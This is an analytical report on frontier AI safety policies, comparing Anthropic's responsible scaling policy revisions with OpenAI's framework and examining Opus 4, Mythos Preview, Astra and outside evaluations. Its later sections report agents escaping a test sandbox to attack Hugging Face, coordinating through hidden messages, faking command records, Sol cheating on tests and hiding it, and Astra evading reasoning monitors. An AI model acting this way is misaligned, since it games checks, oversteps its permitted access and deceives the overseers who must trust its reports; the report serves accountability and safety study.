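| Testing | Tests specified in advance, every three months | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold, every six months | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
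| Safeguards | Specific controls for ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Results that the controls must achieve | ASL-3 protections kept; stronger ones recommended to the industry |
| AI research | No separate threshold | One threshold, then two from March 2025 | One threshold, redefined twice since February |

In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that language.

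Anthropic replaced that promise with two narrower ones. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change.

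Anthropic widened the exception for competition before removing it. In 2023, its example of a case that could justify the exception was a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, it was enough for a rival to be approaching a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger, though it promised to admit the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if others lagged, but under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will add more if others do or if it has a clear lead.

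Anthropic weakened its security standards in two steps. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the reason in its change log: the weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, which was more likely to happen through a general trick than through theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in the same month that version 2.2 took effect, so it is hard to tell whether it was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet. Version 3.0 then moved protection against hackers working for powerful states, a higher standard that Anthropic had never fully defined, into the recommendations for the industry.

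### A threshold for automated research

The clause on AI research has changed the most often. It addresses the worry that models could speed up AI development so much that people could no longer assess new dangers in time. In 2025, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level.

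Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a form of the higher one. Under the current wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles company-wide, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one year. If better chips and better methods each multiply effective compute by 3 in a normal year, the normal gain is ninefold, and two years' progress is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic specified in July 2026 that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

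The timing of these revisions makes them look convenient. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. The July revision took effect on July 8, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the remaining threshold by July 15.

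There is evidence on the other side. Staff were discussing a policy like version 3.0 by January 2025, long before Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models, and these reports supplied part of what the affirmative case would have contained. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic later declared that it had met even the narrower definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

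Under the policy, that declaration leads mostly to work and reporting. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' tendencies, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. The policy calls for a pause only if one of the two promises about competitors applies.

### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and some used only internally. In each report, Anthropic must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and revisit earlier decisions. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain that comparison and describe what it has done to alert the public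 and governments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes such an argument about whether a model might secretly work against the company. Anthropic argues step by step that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehavior it knows about would do little harm, that severe misbehavior it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage. A reader can challenge any of these steps, which is hard to do with a bare statement that a model is safe.

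The reports include unwelcome findings. In the 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, which are part of the ASL-3 protections it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do.

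Outside reviewers have disagreed with the reports, too. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

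Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request one since April 2026. In a required review, the reviewer may publish criticism freely as long as it protects confidential information. Voluntary reviews have had other terms. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

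The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Some goals are specific enough that Anthropic could clearly fail to meet them. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that would match everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that later that month Anthropic added a plan for a policy on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027.

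### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old policy affected people inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. The safeguards for those levels were generally understood to include protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. An employee who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would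 therefore have been calling for a halt that the leadership thought unwise. He felt that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments, since staff can be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are less severe.

Anthropic's declaration in November fits this argument, because the company relied on a forecast to announce that it had met its most serious threshold when it could have waited for firmer evidence. But the declaration was also easier to make because the policy required so little afterward, so the change may have led to more candid warnings by reducing their consequences.

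Karnofsky also thinks that rigid commitments can misdirect effort, and he compares two goals from ASL-3. The goal of making the weapons filters hard to bypass worked well because it got many departments with other priorities to cooperate. The security goal had mixed results. Staff concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, and may have neglected many small, unglamorous improvements. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible for the commercial pain they cause, and fears that excessive demands would lead people to follow a rule's wording but not its purpose, or to turn against safety work.

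Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

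They still had serious concerns. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their policies without adding anything in return. A Risk Report disclosing a high risk will not alarm the public as much as a halt would. They added that Anthropic could have made easy unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes speed limits on AI research, while continuing to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

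### What people had been told

Critics object more to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old policy than to the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once scolded a critic for complaining that the old policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, saying that the conditions were very clear and quoting the pause clause. After version 3.0 came out, he said that he had only described what the conditions were and had not claimed that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

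Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the new version, largely conceded the point. He wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression but notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

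Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's responsible scaling policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the criticism about voluntary commitments, because he thought the policies were meant to make similar regulation more likely.

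Some skeptics had predicted years earlier that competition would weaken the commitments. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, a possibility that Hubinger had taken seriously. By April 2026 the market's probability was near zero. Yet Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thought a company can deserve to be held accountable for making a promise that it was right to break.

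Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the rule in practice. Karnofsky had wanted companies to fear the embarrassment of missing their own standards, and then complained that people treated every loosening of the policy as dishonorable. Mowshowitz's strongest objection was that this anger was what enforced the promises, and that a list of goals the company may revise gives critics much less to be angry about. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is too early to know how long the pause will last or what it will cost.

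Karnofsky worries that a company will bind itself to the wrong action because it can't foresee the future, while his critics worry that it will talk itself out of the right action when the time comes. Anthropic's experience supports Karnofsky on testing, since the company found, and said publicly, that fixed tests and margins did not work as planned. That is a good reason to make the trigger for a pause more flexible, but a poor one for removing the pause, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well promise to wait until it can. Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of competition, having learned that governments and rivals were not going to join in.

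Since February, Anthropic has tightened parts of its policy by giving the trust a say over outside reviewers and requiring itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. It has also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see an unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. By contrast, Anthropic has only ever loosened the pause commitment. The one later addition, in version 3.1, clarified that the company remains free to pause if it chooses. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz predicted that labs would keep changing or ignoring thresholds when the model that crossed them seemed harmless, but would also act on an obvious danger that their thresholds had missed.

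### What the texts require

Judged by its text alone, Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to fixing a consequence in advance, although the company had left the higher safety levels largely undefined. The current version fixes some modest consequences. Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models past the weapons thresholds, and it must publish its reasoning about the other dangers. OpenAI's framework is firmer on paper, since OpenAI can't release a model rated High without sufficient safeguards, but the clause on competitors lets it weaken that requirement. In the worst case, Meta would have to stop work on a model, but only after Meta itself decided that the model uniquely enables a catastrophe.

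Nobody outside Anthropic can trigger a pause under its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must also approve the report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the trust can request a review, but neither can stop a release. The same two officials propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The original promise had the same weakness. Outsiders could protest when Anthropic removed it, but they had no formal way to prevent the removal.

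Outsiders can check more than they could in 2023. They can read the risk arguments, see where Anthropic has removed something, and compare each version of the policy with the last. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review excludes substantive outcomes, so it can show whether Anthropic skipped a step but not whether that step was useful.

The text of a policy can show what a company might have to give up to follow it, but not what the company has actually given up. Maintaining filters and writing reports takes money and skilled staff, and a candid report can embarrass the company. The old commitment could have delayed Anthropic's development by years, based on Karnofsky's estimate of the security it would have needed.

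## What companies did when a model neared a threshold

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made three major public decisions about models that might have become dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and later withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra. Each decision had a downside for the company, but it can be credited to a safety framework only if the company would have acted differently without one.

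### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold for ordinary safeguards to be enough. But it had improved on tests that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. The company decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

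Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not finished evaluating the danger when it released the model. It called the ASL-3 protections a precaution and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

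The word "precaution" conveys Anthropic's uncertainty about the danger, but it suggests more freedom to act than the company had. Anthropic's announcement summarized the policy as requiring stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It had determined this for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4. In effect, it could either apply the ASL-3 safeguards or delay the model's release until slow tests were conclusive.

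The new filters covered a narrow danger, at first only biological weapons. Making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, so Anthropic tried to block methods that reliably get around the filters, rather than every leak of publicly available facts. Vetted customers with legitimate uses could get exemptions.

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to keep thieves from taking the model's weights. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A more experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could take out only 5 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 200 days.

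Anthropic reported no delay to the launch. It said the filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and expected them to block some harmless requests. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range forecast in the standard.

The exception for sophisticated insiders that Anthropic had added to the security standard eight days before the launch was broad. According to Anthropic's policy log, the standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new exception covered any insider who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic did not say how many people that was, but at a company that mainly trains and runs models, it could be much of the technical staff. The exception also matters for theft by outsiders, because hackers often get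 in by taking over an employee's account.

The approval rule and the limits on outgoing data hinder insiders too, so Anthropic's security may have been better than its revised standard required. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old standard on launch day.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had not done before any earlier internal release. In later tests, the model found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

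On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that the policy did not require this. Version 3.0 of the policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not for hacking. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

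The policy that Anthropic replaced in February would probably not have required the restriction either. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, Anthropic had said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation." The February rewrite therefore removed a topic that Anthropic was studying, not a rule that would have kept Mythos Preview off the market. OpenAI had such a rule, and Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's definition of a critical hacking ability.

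Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that the new policy had missed the model's most obvious danger, especially since Anthropic knew about the model when it issued the policy. He took some reassurance from Anthropic's decision not to sell the model to everyone. In his view, everything depends on whether Anthropic will act sensibly, because it doesn't need the policy's orders if it will, and the policy can't save it if it won't. This undersells written rules a little, because without a rule covering this danger, critics could have called Anthropic reckless for selling Mythos Preview to everyone but could not have accused it of breaking its word.

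Anthropic did more than its policy required on the release but may have broken a smaller rule. When it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, the policy required it to publish a discussion of how that model changed its risk assessment. Anthropic published this discussion on April 7, after many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that this early access probably counted as public deployment, a term the policy left undefined. The policy also set a 30-day deadline for internal models that pose significant extra risks. It is unclear whether Anthropic missed it, because the 30 days start only when the company determines that a model qualifies.

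Anthropic then widened access quickly. On June 2 it announced about 150 more partners, which would bring the total to around 200, according to 9to5Mac (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week after the announcement, it released to the general public Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Existing partners got Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of those safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

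The most abrupt restriction came from the US government. On June 12, Anthropic shut off both new models for all customers to comply with an export-control directive about foreign nationals, according to a developer's guide by baeseokjae (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations with the government's approval. Vetted cybersecurity defenders and life scientists can now use its successor, Mythos 5.2.

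Anthropic's own restriction delayed general sales of its most capable class of model by about nine weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that the public release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market. The filing may have added to the pressure to release, but in late May, shortly before it filed, Anthropic had already announced its plan to offer such models to all customers.

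### OpenAI, Hugging Face and Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an evaluation of hacking ability, some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each run to decide whether it could safely resume.

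On August 7, OpenAI raised a separate concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reporting that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with suitable tools is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

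OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, and continued the rest under closer monitoring. This may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified, because OpenAI announced new controls along with its finding. But it did not formally designate Astra as Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so there was never a period when OpenAI called the model Critical and stopped all work on it.

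OpenAI made the broader slowdown public on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

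Some of that burden continues after training resumes. OpenAI now uses detectors that read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

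OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, got full access to its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

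The delay gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards. In tests that tried to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets nearby. Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

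But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had spent heavily on monitoring that relies partly on a model's written reasoning, just as that reasoning was becoming less revealing. OpenAI regards Astra's better behavior as the main protection, which is reasonable if the test results carry over to real use.

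OpenAI also promised to change the framework. On August 18 it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current version, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described a rewrite in progress. Two weeks later OpenAI still judged Astra by its April 2025 definitions, and it does not appear to have published a new version since.

### What caused the restraint

OpenAI's statements connect some of its measures to the incident and others to the framework:

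| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the incident; the August 18 post also cites Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Held back its largest planned run | Both, along with rapid progress in its internal research |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Possible Critical rating |
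| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Possible Critical rating |
| Limited access to Astra's hacking abilities | Critical rating |

The dates suggest that the incident caused the training pause. OpenAI had returned to smaller-scale training by August 18, so a two-week pause probably began by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Fortune (2026) also quotes an explanation that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face."

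The incident also revealed a gap in OpenAI's protections that the framework had not closed. Since February, OpenAI had treated models as High in hacking ability, a level at which the framework required protections against misaligned behavior in large-scale internal use. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it did not use them in the test.

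OpenAI faced other pressures when it delayed Astra. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). OpenAI also had reason to worry about lawsuits, because its models had broken into another company's systems. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

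One piece of evidence supports the framework. OpenAI, which had a threshold for hacking, paused training. Anthropic did not, though it faced much the same public alarm and had found that its own models had breached real systems. The comparison is weak because the incidents differed and Anthropic had another explanation for not pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause.

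The framework is more likely to have prompted the measures aimed at Astra itself, although Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview without any comparable rule. The framework clearly added a public test that OpenAI had defined before it had a model to protect. The test made it harder for OpenAI to keep quiet about a worrying result, and the company announced its doubts within a day, while it was still evaluating the model.

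Anthropic's stated concern about attackers is enough to explain why it restricted access to Mythos Preview, and its scaling policy can't have been the cause. Open access could have harmed Anthropic's customers and its reputation. The law may also have influenced the decision, though Anthropic has not said so. The separate framework it uses for legal compliance counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, and a large hacking campaign could plausibly cause that much.

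The safeguards for Opus 4 are the strongest evidence that a framework makes a difference. No incident or public outcry preceded them, and Anthropic built them to a standard it had already written. Karnofsky's account of how the goal got departments with other priorities to cooperate also supports this. A company worried about biological weapons might have built filters without a framework, but probably not with the same deadline or breadth.

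### Conduct compared with the texts

Anthropic did what its policy required for a model like Opus 4, after making the security requirements easier to meet. OpenAI only partly carried out the halt its policy called for, but it also paused training on other models, which the rule for Critical models did not clearly require. The written rules were therefore a poor guide to what the companies gave up. Someone who had read only the policies would have expected Anthropic to release Mythos Preview and OpenAI to stop developing Astra.

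Management made all three decisions. Outside red-teamers contributed evidence on Opus 4 but could not have forced Anthropic to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. Under the new monitoring rule, on-call teams below management are expected to stop a suspicious run they can't explain, but they have no such power over a release. The US government was the only outsider known to have stopped sales of any of these models, and it did so under export controls, not a safety framework.

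Outsiders could see what the companies announced and test the released models, but they had to trust the companies about most of the rest. OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of its training pause, the size of the run it held back or the total cost.

Both companies still gave up something they valued by delaying their models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Red-teaming and system cards had not led to a comparable delay in the cases examined earlier. But these delays lasted weeks, while the pause that Anthropic's leaders feared under their old policy could have lasted years. Each company was selling a public version of its model within about two months of announcing its concerns.

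## Outside evaluators and the limits of their access

When Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to do about Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra, they were judging models they had built and wanted to sell. A company in that position chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model, and interprets the results. Even honest employees who hope for a reassuring answer may stop looking once they have one. Outside evaluation was meant to add the judgment of people with no stake in the launch.

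One early outside evaluator was ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. The team got early access to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, tested whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers, and reported its results in March 2023. OpenAI noted in GPT-4's system card that the team did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further. ARC Evals became a separate nonprofit later that year and took the name METR in December, according to METR's *Updates*.

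Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specializes in testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The US government created its own AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within its standards agency. The two institutes test the labs' models mostly under voluntary agreements.

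According to its website, METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. That makes it more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, which is paid by the company it audits. But it still needs the labs' permission to see a model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The three produced without company involvement are all about DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

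### The terms of one evaluation

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is a useful example because METR published the terms with the result (METR, 2026). METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it access to the final version of the model and a version without safeguards, and let it read the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a technical setup guide and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used its own tests, so it had a say in what to measure, but it depended on OpenAI for anything that wasn't public.

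Evaluators previously had less access than this. For GPT-4.5, in early 2025, METR received an earlier version of the model a week before release, according to a copy of its account at Longterm Wiki. For GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist," and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. A checklist can reveal a problem that testers would miss, but the testers have to trust the company's answers.

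METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

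| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The inference was reasonable, but it left the outside evaluator partly dependent on the developer's own numbers.

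OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text. The two organizations informally understood that this review was meant to check for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability."

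METR's result didn't bind OpenAI. R&D World reported that the company began offering Sol to selected partners on June 26, the same day METR published its summary. If METR had concluded that Sol was Critical, OpenAI's management would still have decided whether to agree.

METR also found that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior. METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected the incidents and told METR about them. It said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them. METR thought testing a model before release could not rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

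### Six days at OpenAI

METR got some of that access a month later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent six days on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their report for METR is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had proposed publicly. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded similar behavior during training since May and a later compromise of its own systems. The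 investigators agreed not to assess whether the safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice after it raised doubts about the data.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
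| August 5–6 | About 285 in total | A better picture, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in total | The vast majority of the relevant activity was available |

To check whether the data was complete, the investigators took a random sample of messages that agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. If they couldn't find a message's writer, part of the record was missing. When OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample from the first 285 transcripts, it found that those transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and almost all the rest to a particular agent.

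The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each one had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

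Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so they put enormous effort into getting past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

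At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked records of commands. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The fakes found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They learned of the faked records only on the third visit, two weeks after the investigation had been due to end.

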